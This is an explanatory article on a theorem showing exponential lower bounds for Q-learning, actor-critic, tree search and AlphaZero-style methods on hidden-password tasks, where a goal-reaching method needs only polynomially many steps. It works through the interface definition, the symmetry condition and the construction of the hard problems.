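# Limits on the efficiency of model-free and planning-based reinforcement learning

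## What are model-free learning and tree search, and when do they count as inefficient?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In *A Limitation on Black-Box Dynamics Approaches to Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025) proved that on certain tasks, every method in a large class, including many standard ones, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The class includes Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of their surroundings, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, which plans ahead with a model of the game. The tasks are not hard in themselves, since a much simpler method, which records a state where it found reward and learns which actions lead there, solves them in a number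 of steps that grows only polynomially.

### The decision problem

The theorem concerns tasks of fixed length. An attempt begins in some state, and the agent (the program that makes the choices) picks an action. The environment returns a reward and a next state. This repeats until the agent has taken H actions, and H is called the horizon. The record of one attempt, s0, a0, r0, s1, a1 and so on up to the final state, is a trajectory. The dynamics, written P(r, s′ | s, a), give the probability of receiving reward r and moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s.

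A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected total reward over the H steps. This setup is called a finite-horizon Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. In the version the theorem uses, there are two actions, 0 and 1, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a state is a list of numbers plus a step counter.

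Most methods work through an estimate of future reward. The value function V(s) gives the largest expected total reward obtainable from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) gives the same quantity on the condition that the agent takes action a first. The Bellman equation ties the values of neighbouring states together:

Q(s, a) = expected value of ( r + V(s′) ), where V(s′) = the larger of Q(s′, 0) and Q(s′, 1)

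and V is zero once the attempt is over. Take a task of two steps. From the start, action 0 pays 0.2 and leads to a state where the best remaining action pays 0.3. Action 1 pays nothing and leads to a state where the best remaining action pays 0.9. Then Q(start, 0) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and Q(start, 1) = 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, so V(start) = 0.9, and the right first move is the one with no immediate payoff. If action 1 reached the good state only half the time, and otherwise a dead end, its value would drop to 0.45 and action 0 would be the better choice.

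The equation is useful because it turns a question about whole trajectories into one about single transitions. An agent with the correct Q-function doesn't need to plan ahead, since it can take the action with the highest Q-value. But those values must first be found, and there are usually far too many states to list in a table, so practical systems approximate the function with a neural network.

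### Learning without a model

A model-free method learns a policy or a value function directly from trajectories and never tries to represent the dynamics. Q-learning is the standard example. It starts with some guess for every Q(s, a), often zero, and then repeats four steps:

1. In state s, take the action with the highest current Q, or now and then a random one for the sake of exploration.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
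3. Compute a target, r plus the highest current Q available in s′.
4. Move Q(s, a) some way towards the target.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a small example. Three cells stand in a column with an exit at each end, and leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by a discount factor of 0.9, so shorter routes score higher. All table entries start at zero. On the first attempt, the agent wanders up and down and eventually leaves by the lower exit, which changes only the entry for "down from the bottom cell", to 1. On the second attempt, "down from the middle cell" becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, "down from the top cell" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward, here by one cell per attempt. Until the agent receives its first reward, every target is 0 and the table does not change.

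When a neural network replaces the table, the learner adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. It computes the target with an older, frozen copy of the network to keep training stable. A common variant, fitted Q-iteration, trains a new network each round and uses the previous round's network to compute the targets. In both methods, the update uses the next state s′ only to get its score from the old network. Pinon (2025) bases much of the argument of his doctoral thesis, *Computational limitations in Artificial Intelligence algorithms*, on this observation.

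Policy-gradient methods skip the Q-function and adjust the policy. The simplest of them runs the current policy for a while, looks at the total reward that followed each action, and changes the policy's parameters so that actions with high totals become more probable. The rule is easy to state, but the totals are very noisy, because a good action may have bad luck after it. So most systems add a critic, a learned value function V that supplies an expectation to compare against. The policy is then the actor, and the pair is an actor-critic method. After each transition the learner computes

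δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and raises the probability of the action if δ is positive, or lowers it if δ is negative. If the critic puts the current state at 0.5, the action pays nothing, and the critic puts the next state at 0.8, then δ = 0.3 and the action becomes more likely. The critic learns from the same number, by moving V(s) towards r + V(s′). Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a widely used method of this family, also limits how far one update can shift the policy. Here again s′ enters only as a score.

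### Planning with a model

Model-based methods use the environment's dynamics, which are either written down by a person, like the rules of chess, or learned from data. As Pinon points out, the field has no agreed formal definition of the boundary between model-free and model-based, and the label "model-based" covers very different methods. The simplest use of a model is as a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state.

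When it has to choose an action, a tree search planner simulates both actions from the current state. It then uses each of the two resulting states as a starting point for simulating both actions again, and so on to some depth d. Finally, it picks a first action that leads to the highest total reward it has found. With two actions, a full tree of depth d takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 2 simulated transitions, which is 2,046 at depth 10 and about 2.1 million at depth 20.

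Nobody can search chess to the end this way, and AlphaZero gets by with a tiny part of the tree because it uses a learned policy and a learned value function to decide where to look. For each decision it runs a fixed number of rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current state, walk down the part of the tree built so far. At each node choose the action with the largest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n), where Q is the average result of that action so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries of all actions at that node, and c is a constant.
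2. On reaching the edge of the tree, simulate the possible actions there and add the resulting states as new nodes.
3. Let the value network score the position.
4. Carry that score back up the path and update the averages and the counts.

Suppose a node has had four tries, three of action 0 with an average of 0.2 and one of action 1 with an average of 0.3, and the policy network gives each action probability 0.5. With c = 1, action 0 scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.45 and action 1 scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.8. The search therefore tries action 1, partly because it has the better average and partly because it has been tried less often. After the last round, AlphaZero picks its real action with probability proportional to the number of times the search tried it, or to some power of that number. It then trains the policy network to imitate those proportions and the value network to predict the outcome,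 which makes the next search better.

AlphaZero therefore both scores the next state and simulates further from it. But it is never trained on which action produces which next state, and neither are Q-learning, actor-critic methods or plain tree search. Pinon formally defines the class of methods that share this property and calls them black-box dynamics methods.

### Two kinds of cost

A method can be sample-inefficient, meaning it needs many transitions from the real environment, or computationally inefficient, meaning it needs many operations, including those used to simulate transitions. A chess program that knows the rules can examine a million positions without playing a game, so it uses a lot of computation but no real transitions. A robot that learns by Q-learning does little computation per transition, but it has to physically move its arm to collect each one.

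When practitioners call model-free methods inefficient, they usually mean sample inefficient. Murphy writes that value-based and policy-search methods can be very sample inefficient, and gives this as a main reason to learn a model, which can replace some of the real experience. Replacing real experience with simulated experience doesn't avoid the theorem's lower bound, which counts every transition a method requests, real or simulated. The bound therefore applies even to a planner with unlimited access to a perfect simulator, and for planners it limits computation. An earlier version of the paper, *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2023), adds that for some methods the same bound also limits samples. The clearest example is a learner that draws every transition from the real environment.

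Efficiency depends on how fast both costs grow with the horizon H. A cost is polynomial in H if it is at most a constant times a fixed power of H, and exponential if it grows by a constant factor each time H increases by one.

| Horizon H | H³ | 2^H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

At a billion steps per second, 2^50 steps take thirteen days and 2^100 steps take about forty trillion years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times faster extends the reachable horizon by only ten steps. At short horizons, however, a polynomial method can take more steps than an exponential one. For example, H^10 is larger than 2^H for every H from 2 to 58. A proof that one method is polynomial and another exponential therefore shows which takes fewer steps at long enough horizons,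 but not which takes fewer at H = 15.

### The hidden password

The simplest task that takes exponentially many attempts is guessing a password. The agent picks 0 or 1 at each of L steps, and at the end it receives reward 1 if every choice matched a hidden sequence and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible sequences for L = 3 and more than a million for L = 20.

Researchers call such tasks combination locks and have used them for decades as hard cases for learning algorithms. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the idea back at least to Koenig and Simmons, and uses a lock to show how Q-learning fails when it explores only by taking occasional random actions. If all entries start at zero and every observed reward is zero, no entry changes until the agent happens to get the whole opening sequence right. In that construction the sequence takes up the first half of the episode,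 so with A actions the agent's chance of completing it is at most A^(−H/2) per attempt, and it needs on the order of A^(H/2) attempts.

But that failure comes from the exploration rule, and a better rule can fix it when the states reveal whether an action was right. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents a lock in which the right action moves the agent one place along a chain and the wrong one sends it to a terminal state. Random play reaches the end of the chain with exponentially small probability. An agent that remembers where it has been and prefers moves it has not yet tried loses at most one attempt at each position, so it needs about 50 attempts to open a lock of length 50, instead of 2^50.

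In the hard version constructed in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), the agent receives the same dummy observation at each step whatever it does, and only the final reward carries information. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the early actions in such a task to the dials of a lock that gives no click, and credits the first lower bounds on the number of attempts needed to Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) and Jin and colleagues (2020).

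To prove that no method beats brute force here, we can treat each complete sequence of choices as one arm of a bandit, a slot machine with many arms. Each try pulls one arm and shows what it pays. There are A = 2^L arms (A now counts arms, not actions). One arm always pays 1 and the rest always pay 0. A method gets K tries and must then name the paying arm.

Suppose first that the method involves no randomness, and that the paying arm is equally likely to be any of the A. The method chooses its first arm. If the arm pays, the search is over. If it pays 0, the method chooses a second arm, and that choice can depend only on what has happened so far, which is a single 0. The same goes for the third arm, after two 0s, and for all the others. So as long as no arm has paid, the list of arms that the method will try is fixed in advance, however clever its rule for adapting, and the list contains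 at most K different arms. With probability 1 − K/A the paying arm is not on the list. In that case the method has to guess among the A − K arms that remain, all equally likely, and guesses right with probability 1/(A − K). Multiplying out, it fails with probability

(1 − K/A) × (1 − 1/(A − K)) = 1 − (K + 1)/A

which is close to 1 − K/A whenever A is large.

Randomising the method does not help. A randomised method is a deterministic one that takes a string of coin flips as extra input. Its average success over all positions of the paying arm is also an average over coin strings, so at least one string must do as well as the average. Fixing that string gives a deterministic method that does at least as well on average, and the formula already covers deterministic methods. If the average failure rate over positions of the paying arm is 1 − (K + 1)/A, then at least one position has a failure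 rate that high. Pinon and colleagues give this argument with the slightly looser bound 1 − K/A − 1/(A − K).

For a password of twenty binary choices, the number of possible passwords, A, is 1,048,576. A thousand tries fail with probability 99.9 per cent. Reducing this probability to one third takes about 700,000 tries, and each further choice in the password doubles the number of tries needed.

All of this depends on the feedback carrying so little information. Suppose the lock instead reported how many of the L choices were right. The agent could try all zeros, then flip one choice at a time, keeping each flip that raises the count and undoing each one that lowers it. That takes L + 1 tries, or 21 for a password of twenty choices.

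### Why a limit needs a separation

Q-learning and tree search both need around 2^L tries to find the password, but so does every possible method, because the task provides no information that would speed up the search. The bound is therefore not a criticism of either method. A method is inefficient only if it uses far more tries than the task requires, and the way to show this is to find another method that solves the task with far fewer.

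A separation is a proof that every method in one class needs exponentially many steps on a family of problems, while some method outside the class needs only polynomially many on the same problems. Gaps can also be smaller than exponential. Pinon cites work by Tu and Recht, who found a polynomial gap in favour of a model-based method on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. They also reviewed the literature on problems small enough for a table and found that neither model-based nor model-free methods were clearly better.

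Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne prove an exponential separation between the simple goal-reaching method and black-box dynamics methods. For any tolerated failure probability p, the goal-reaching method finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − p, using a number of samples and a number of operations that are both polynomial in H and 1/p. But for any black-box dynamics method whose number of requests grows more slowly than 2^H, there is a problem in the family on which it outputs a suboptimal policy with probability at least one third.

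The phrase "some problem in the family" is needed because no single password is hard for every method. A program with that password written into it opens the lock on the first try. If the family has one problem for each possible password, a program with a fixed guess is right about only one of them.

The efficient method could have a similar unfair advantage. In 2019, Wen Sun and colleagues showed an exponential separation between model-free methods and a model-based one. Pinon objects that the model-based method was given its goal state in advance, information a designer can seldom count on having. The goal-reaching method in the newer theorem instead finds its goal from the rewards it observes.

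The goal-reaching method still needs information that the bare password task does not provide. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne change the task so that some attempts reach the rewarded state by an easy route, and the final state of every other attempt records which choices were right. For the goal-reaching method, the task is now closer to a lock that reports how many digits are correct. The hard part of the proof is showing that, for a black-box dynamics method, the task is still like a lock that gives no feedback on partly correct guesses.

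## Which algorithms does the theorem cover?

To show that the password stays hidden from a class of methods, the theorem needs an exact rule about what those methods can learn from a state. Pinon and colleagues developed their rule from an older one that covered only model-free methods.

### States as lists of scores

A 2006 definition, based on memory, counted a method as model-free if it stored far fewer numbers than a full table of transition probabilities. This makes sense when there are few enough states to list, but it is of little use for methods built on neural networks. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, proposed a definition based on information. Let G be a set of functions that each assign a number to a state and an action. The G-profile of a state is the list of those numbers for every function in G and every action. An algorithm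 is model-free with respect to G if it accesses states only through their G-profiles.

If G holds two functions and there are two actions, a profile is a list of four numbers. The algorithm cannot distinguish two states with the same four numbers, even if one is a photograph of a kitchen and the other of a car park.

The familiar methods fit this definition. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Process*, a poster by Sun, Jiang and colleagues on the same work, lists Q-learning when G is a set of Q-functions, policy-gradient methods when G is a set of policies, and actor-critic methods when G contains both. Training by gradient descent also fits. An algorithm can estimate how a score depends on one weight of a network by comparing the scores when that weight is slightly higher and slightly lower. Both scores are in the profile if G contains every setting of the weights.

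When a problem is small enough for a table, the profile can identify the state, because G can include, for each state, a function that equals 1 on that state and 0 on all others. The profile loses information only when there are too many states to list and G is a restricted set.

Sun and colleagues used this loss of information to build a hard family of problems. In each attempt, the agent chooses −1 or +1 d times and then takes one forced step, so H = d + 2. The state is a row of d entries, all 0 at the start, and the environment records each choice in the next entry. On the forced step, it compares the row with a hidden path and changes each mismatched entry to 2. The reward is 1 if the final row contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

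Suppose the hidden path is (−1, +1, +1, −1) and the agent plays (−1, −1, +1, +1). The final row is (−1, 2, +1, 2). Anyone who can read the row and knows how the family works will change the second and fourth choices and collect the reward on the next attempt.

A model-free algorithm gets the profile of that row instead. Sun and colleagues take G to be the set of all Q-functions and policies that are optimal for some problem in the family. Every problem in the family has the same reward function, so these Q-functions all give 0 to a final row with a 2 in it and 1 to a final row without. The profile of (−1, 2, +1, 2), like that of every other failed row, is therefore a string of zeros. Before the last step, the profile shows only which hidden paths begin with the choices made so far, which adds nothing to the algorithm's own record of those choices. Its inputs are the same as on a lock that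 sends every failed attempt to a single dead end, so the password argument applies.

A model-based algorithm that starts with the list of candidate models finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of attempts polynomial in H. But if a model-free algorithm's number of attempts grows more slowly than 2^H, then on some problem in the family it has at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy whose expected reward is more than 1/2 below the best.

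Gaps on better-behaved problems are much smaller. In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) studied a controller that steers a noisy linear system, with n state variables and d inputs, to keep a quadratic cost low. On a simple family of such systems, they compared fitting a model by least squares with running policy gradient. After N attempts, the model-based controller's excess cost is at most of order nd/N, and no method can improve on the dependence on n and d. For policy gradient, the excess cost is at least of order d²n/N, even when the algorithm is given the exact advantage of each action (how much better the action is than the policy's average). If it is given only the exact value function, the bound rises to dn²T/N, where T is the length of an attempt. The model-based method is therefore better by a factor of d in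 the first case and nT in the second. With 10 inputs, 50 state variables and attempts of 20 steps, those factors are 10 and 1,000, leaving constants aside, though the gap grows only as a power of the problem's size. In the literature on table-sized problems, Tu and Recht found that the best guarantees for the two types of method differed only in their dependence on the horizon, and it was an open question whether even that difference was real.

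### Two complaints about the older definition

Pinon has two objections to the exponential result. One is that the model-based algorithm receives the reward function along with the list of candidate models, so it knows before its first attempt that rows without a 2 earn a reward. A learner that didn't know this and had only received rewards of zero would have no reason to prefer one final row to another. Sun and colleagues treat a known reward function as the standard assumption for problems of this type, and in a sense the model-free algorithms have the reward function too, since it is built into the functions in G.

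The other objection is that real algorithms don't use G. A deep Q-learner starts from random weights and passes through many functions that are not optimal for any problem in the family. It is unclear whether this matters, and Pinon grants that it would be odd if Q-learning needed wrong Q-functions to succeed. But Sun and colleagues themselves showed that the bound depends heavily on the choice of G. For each entry of the row, they invented three extra reward functions, which give a reward if the entry is not −1, not +1 and not 2, respectively. They then added to G the Q-functions that are optimal under these rewards. The enlarged profile reveals every entry of the row, and the number of attempts needed drops from exponential to constant. Sun and colleagues defend the original G as the natural choice, because it is the smallest set certain to contain the right Q-function and policy.

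The definition also excludes planners. A model-free algorithm in this sense plays each attempt from beginning to end and cannot test what would have happened if it had acted differently from a state in the middle. AlphaZero, a planner, tests alternative actions for every move.

### An interface between method and problem

Pinon defines a black-box dynamics method as one that can still work when a program sits between it and the problem and handles every request for a transition. He calls this program the interface.

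A request consists of the reference number of a state, an action, and a function F that the method has chosen. The interface then does the following:

1. It looks up the state s that belongs to the number.
2. It draws a reward r and a next state s′ from the true dynamics.
3. It gives s′ the next unused reference number.
4. It computes f = F(s′, D), where D is its internal dataset of past transitions.
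5. It adds the entry (s, a, r, f) to D.
6. It returns r, the new reference number and f to the method.

The method never receives s′. It gets a number that stands for s′ and whatever F computes from it.

The numbers follow the order in which the method reached the states. If it has started one attempt and requested 17 transitions, it holds the numbers 0 to 17. It can then go back to state 12, request action 1 this time, and receive a new state numbered 18. So it can play whole attempts or branch off from any state it has already reached, which is all a tree search needs. The method learns nothing else about the states from their numbers. If it reaches the same state twice, that state gets two numbers.

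The dataset D serves as a replay buffer, the store of past experience that many deep learning methods train on. Each entry contains the full state in which the method acted, but only the evaluation f of the next state.

The learning happens in F, which takes a state and the dataset D and returns a fixed number of real numbers. F can do any amount of computation, so it can initialise a neural network, train it on all of D, apply it to s′ and return the scores. The method can also use a different F for each request.

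Without a further condition, the interface would hide nothing, since a method could choose an F that simply copies the state into its output. Pinon therefore requires F to treat the coordinates of a state symmetrically. Let p be any reshuffling of the coordinates, with the step counter left alone. Then F must satisfy

F(s, D) = F(p(s), p(D))

where p(D) is the dataset with every state in it reshuffled in the same way. An F that returns the first coordinate of s fails this test. It gives 1 for the state (1, 0) and 0 after a swap.

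The condition allows a trained network to treat coordinates differently, and so to give the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) different scores, as long as the difference comes from the data. Suppose F fits a linear function to data in which (1, 0) has target 3 and (0, 1) has target 5, then evaluates it at (1, 0). The fitted weights are 3 and 5, and F returns 3. If we swap the coordinates everywhere, (0, 1) has target 3 and (1, 0) has target 5, so the fitted weights are 5 and 3. F now evaluates the function at (0, 1) and again returns 3.

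The restriction matters when the data don't distinguish between some of the coordinates. Suppose that states have three coordinates and that every state in D has a zero in the second and third. Swapping those two coordinates leaves D unchanged, so F must return the same output for (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The lower bound depends on this consequence.

In the 2023 preprint, Pinon and colleagues used a slightly more generous interface, through which the method also received the full state s after acting from it. They point out that the bound covers even methods designed specifically for the hard problems. The designer may build in full knowledge of the family, except for which password is in force, as long as the method works through the interface.

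### Fitted Q-iteration, translated

Fitted Q-iteration, the variant of Q-learning that trains a new network each round, shows how the test works. Suppose each attempt lasts 10 steps and each round collects 1,000 transitions, or 100 attempts. The previous round's network, Q̄, supplies the targets. During the attempts, the algorithm usually chooses the action that Q̄ scores highest and occasionally chooses a random one.

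The algorithm uses s′ for three things: computing the target, choosing the next action, and starting the next transition. The first two require the scores of s′, which the interface provides through f. The third requires a starting state, which the interface provides through the reference number.

Pinon puts the whole learning procedure into F. When F receives a state s and the dataset D, it does this:

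1. It cuts D into consecutive batches of 1,000 entries and picks the last complete batch.
2. It initialises a network. For each entry (s, a, r, f) in the batch, it takes one gradient step that moves Q(s, a) towards r plus the larger of the two numbers in f.
3. It applies the trained network to the state it was asked about and returns the two scores, one for each action.

The remaining method starts an attempt and gets a reference number and two scores. It uses the scores to pick an action, then sends the number, the action and F to the interface. The interface returns a reward, a new number and two new scores, and the method repeats the process with the new number and scores.

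In the third round, the last complete batch is the second one, so F is training on the second batch and its network serves as Q̄. Suppose the method takes action 1 in a state s and receives a reward of 0 and the scores (0.2, 0.6) for the next state s′. The interface stores the entry (s, 1, 0, (0.2, 0.6)). The method then takes action 1 again because 0.6 is the higher score, unless it explores at random. When the third batch is complete, F trains on it, and the target for this entry is 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. The original algorithm would have computed the same target by applying Q̄ to s′.

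After training, the policy has to act on real states, so the interface has a function that applies F to any state without drawing a transition. The policy picks the action with the higher score.

The translation is very wasteful because it trains a network from scratch at every request. This doesn't affect the argument, since the theorem bounds the number of requests, not the amount of computation. Apart from the call that starts each attempt, the translated method makes exactly one request for each transition the original draws. So if the translated method needs exponentially many requests, the original needs exponentially many transitions.

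### Actor-critic, tree search and AlphaZero

For an actor-critic method, F returns the critic's value for the state and the actor's probability for each action. The method draws its next action from these probabilities. F trains the critic on the last complete batch, with r plus the stored value of the next state as the target. It trains the actor by going through the whole dataset in order and repeating every past update. Pinon's basic version weights each actor update by r + V(s′), without subtracting V(s).

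Plain tree search doesn't use F because it needs no learning. The planner gets a reference number for its current state from the interface and builds the tree from that state, making one request for each simulated transition. If a request returns the reward, the planner takes the action that leads to it.

AlphaZero combines the two. F returns the value and the policy probabilities for each new node, and the method keeps the search tree, with its counts and averages, outside the interface. The policy network learns from the search proportions, but the interface has no slot for storing them. Pinon's solution is that, for every real move, the method chooses an F that returns the search proportions unchanged along with the value and the probabilities, so they are stored in D as part of f. During the search, the method stores nothing through the interface, which keeps simulated transitions out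 of the training data.

Unlike the published AlphaZero, this version plays against an environment instead of itself, trains the value network on the next state's value instead of the final outcome, and applies the networks to every new node, which multiplies the work by a constant. None of these differences affects an exponential bound. According to Pinon, the formalism could also cover methods that learn from several steps at once, but it would be harder to read.

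The preprint had full translations of fitted Q-iteration, an actor-critic method and tree search, and the later text adds AlphaZero. Pinon chose these four to represent the main categories of reinforcement learning. They also cover the common ways to explore: occasional random actions, sampling from the current policy, and AlphaZero's bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. PPO has no translation of its own, but it belongs to the actor-critic family, and its limit on the size of each update depends on policy probabilities that F can compute.

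### What the definition shuts out

A method falls outside the class if it uses the next state for more than scoring it or continuing from it. Pinon names these cases:

- A method that learns a model of the dynamics and sends gradients back through it, to find out how a small change in an action would change the outcome.
- A method that looks inside a model, for example by turning its rules into constraints for a mathematical solver.
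- A method that learns an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from the present state towards a given later one. The goal-reaching method that solves the hard problems belongs here.

The theorem still covers a planner that uses its model only to produce next states, because the interface can replace the model and produce those states without error.

The formal definition, read strictly, withholds less information than this list suggests. A state enters D as soon as the method acts from it, so the entries from one attempt list its states in order. The definition allows an F that pairs each entry with the next, which could learn how actions change the state. No F can train on the final state of an attempt, because no action follows it and it never enters D as a state. The theorem therefore covers a somewhat larger class of algorithms than its informal description suggests,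 but this depends on the hard problems putting all the information about the password in final states.

### How fair is the symmetry condition?

The symmetry condition is natural for a learner with no prior knowledge of its inputs, since there is no reason to process one coordinate differently from another. Real neural networks don't satisfy the condition exactly, because training starts from random weights, which happen to favour some coordinates over others.

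Pinon answers with a proof about the distribution of trained networks. The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies the input by a matrix W, with one column for each coordinate. The entries of W are usually drawn independently from the same distribution, so reshuffling its columns gives an equally likely matrix. Suppose we reshuffle the coordinates of the dataset and the columns of W in the same way before training. The first layer's output doesn't change, so the later layers and their gradients don't change either, and the update to W is the old update with its columns reshuffled. This remains true at every training step. A network trained on reshuffled data and applied to a state reshuffled in the same way therefore gives each possible score with the same probability as a network trained and applied without reshuffling. If F returns the average score over all random initialisations,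 it satisfies the condition exactly.

An actual learner, though, has one network rather than an average over initialisations. In the three-coordinate example, the second and third coordinates are zero in all the data, so plain gradient descent never changes the weights attached to them, and those weights keep their random starting values. A particular network may score (0, 1, 0) at 0.13 and (0, 0, 1) at −0.08, although both scores have the same distribution over initialisations. An algorithm with access to its starting weights could in principle infer from a score which state produced it, and a bound based on exact symmetry does not cover such an algorithm. Pinon writes only that trained networks "practically satisfy" the condition.

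The gap looks harmless for these methods because none of them decodes its own scores. Standard Q-learning also sets the value of every final state to zero, so it never scores the states that hold the information. We need experiments to find out whether accidental differences between coordinates help a real network, and the networks in Pinon's experiments started from ordinary random weights.

Convolutional networks, which are standard for images, are a harder case. They slide small filters across neighbouring pixels, so they depend on the order of the inputs. If the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, a convolutional network loses most of its advantage, while a fully connected one learns as well as before. Pinon accepts that convolutional networks break the condition, but replies that they usually serve as a front end, which turns the image into a list of features (a latent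 space) for an ordinary network without this built-in dependence on order to process. The result would apply to the features.

This is convincing if the front end is fixed, because the list of features is then the state, and the theorem holds for problems whose features behave like those in the hard family. If the front end trains with the rest of the system, the features change as rewards come in. The symmetry proof starts from a plain matrix applied to fixed inputs, so it no longer covers the whole system. Pinon believes, but does not prove, that the result extends to any sufficiently broad prior. A narrow prior defeats the bound, since a designer who knew which coordinate of the final state belonged to which step could write an F that reads off the right choices directly.

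Pinon also proves a version of the theorem without the symmetry condition, in which the method can't choose F. The interface keeps the reference numbers, so it still covers planners, but it describes each state by its G-profile, where G is the set of optimal Q-functions and policies, as in the older definition. The hard problems are the same except for one extra step, which delays the reward until after the informative state, and the same separation follows. But the old complaint applies again, because real algorithms score states with functions that are not in G.

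The main theorem requires the informative states to be final, because otherwise they would enter D. The second version has the advantage of not requiring this, so the state that the method needs to reach could be an intermediate stage of a longer task. Both versions make awkward assumptions, but the assumptions differ, so the result seems unlikely to be an artifact of either set.

### A bound on samples or on computation?

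The abstract of the 2023 preprint describes the lower bound as one on "interactions with the environment". The abstract of the published paper, by Pinon and colleagues, refers to computational efficiency and names AlphaZero as a method the limit covers. Both versions make the same mathematical claim, that a method making fewer than exponentially many calls to the interface fails on some problem. The wording changed, probably because a call means different things for different methods.

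Fitted Q-iteration draws every transition from the environment, so a bound on the number of calls limits both its samples and its computation. For a tree search planner that knows the rules, the bound limits only computation.

The practical difference between Q-learning on a robot and planning in a simulator is large. At a horizon of 40, the hidden sequence in the hard problems has 38 choices, and 2^38 is about 275 billion. A robot that learns by Q-learning and takes ten actions a second would need about 870 years to collect that many transitions. A planner that simulates a billion transitions a second would need less than five minutes. At a horizon of 60, even the planner would need about nine years.

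AlphaZero lies between the two. If its search simulates 100 transitions for each real move, a million calls to the interface amount to about 9,900 real moves. The theorem sets a lower limit on the total number of calls, not on the number of real moves. A planner with a learned simulator may need only the few real transitions it takes to learn the simulator, and the theorem sets no lower limit on that number.

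Sun and colleagues proved a bound on samples, meaning real attempts. Pinon says he could widen the class beyond model-free methods for two reasons, because he bounded computation instead of samples and because he used the interface with its reference numbers. A bound on samples alone could not have covered a planner with a perfect simulator, because such a planner needs no samples.

The count understates the computation these methods use, because it treats each call as one unit and leaves out the work inside F, where all the training takes place. Even a method with unlimited computing power for training its networks would need exponentially many transitions, real or simulated.

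## How does the proof work?

Pinon's exact statement of the theorem is that there is a family of problems with two properties:

1. For any problem in the family and any δ between 0 and 1, the toy goal-reaching method outputs an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of attempts it samples and the number of operations it performs are at most polynomial in H and 1/δ.
2. For any black-box dynamics method that makes o(2^H) calls to the interface, there is a problem in the family on which the method outputs a suboptimal policy with probability at least 1/3.

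Here δ is the failure probability the user will tolerate, not the error signal of an actor-critic method. The notation o(2^H) means the number of calls, divided by 2^H, shrinks to zero as H grows. Both H^100 and 1.9^H meet this condition, so the bound rules out even some methods that make exponentially many calls.

### A free branch and a lock branch

Each problem has a horizon H and a hidden word b, which is a string of H − 2 binary digits. A state consists of the step counter and 3(H − 2) + 1 numbers:

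- the record, with H − 2 entries, which stores the choices made so far;
- the right marks, with H − 2 entries;
- the wrong marks, with H − 2 entries;
- the switch, a single entry that shows which branch the attempt is in.

All of these are 0 at the start. The first action has no effect, because the environment flips a fair coin to decide whether the attempt enters the free branch or the lock branch.

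In the free branch, the switch is 0 and the actions do nothing. Every entry stays at 0 until the last step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state where all the right marks are 1 and every other entry is 0.

In the lock branch, the switch is 1, and the environment writes each of the next H − 2 actions into the record. The last action has no effect. During the last step, the environment compares the record with b. For each position, it sets the right mark to 1 if the choice matched or the wrong mark to 1 if it did not. It then resets the record and the switch to 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 if every choice matched and 0 otherwise.

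An agent that plays b in the lock branch therefore ends in the same state that closes the free branch. This is why the record and the switch are reset. Without the reset, a winning attempt in the lock branch would end with b in the record and a 1 in the switch, so the lock branch would never reach the rewarding state that the agent had seen in the free branch.

The best policy collects a reward of 1 in every attempt. A policy that always plays a wrong word collects that reward only in the free branch, so it averages 1/2. Random play averages only slightly more, 1/2 + 1/2^(H−1).

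Pinon and colleagues used a slightly different free branch in the 2023 preprint, where the agent reaches the rewarding state with probability 1/3 and otherwise ends with all zeros and no reward. The change affects only how soon a random player sees the rewarding state. Counting free-branch rewards alone, the player needs five attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it in the later version, and seventeen in the preprint.

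### The case H = 4, b = 01

With H = 4, a state has seven numbers besides the step counter, written below in the order record, right marks, wrong marks, switch. For example, 01 00 00 1 is a state in the lock branch after the choices 0 and 1. The agent acts four times, but only the second and third actions count.

In the free branch, the state is 00 00 00 0 after each of the first three actions and 00 11 00 0 at the end. In the lock branch, there are four possible sequences of choices:

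| Choices | State before the last step | Final state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 00 00 00 1 | 00 10 01 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 01 00 00 1 | 00 11 00 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 10 00 00 1 | 00 00 11 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 11 00 00 1 | 00 01 10 0 | 0 |

Anyone who knows the layout can work out b from any single row. After the choices 1, 0, both wrong marks are 1, so b is the opposite word, 01. After 0, 0, the first choice was right and the second wrong, which again gives 01. This works at every horizon, so one failed attempt is enough to determine b.

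### The lower bound

The reference numbers that the interface returns contain no information about b. Nothing in the free branch depends on b, and until the last step of the lock branch, the state is a copy of the method's own choices. So the method can learn about b only from the final reward and from F applied to a final state.

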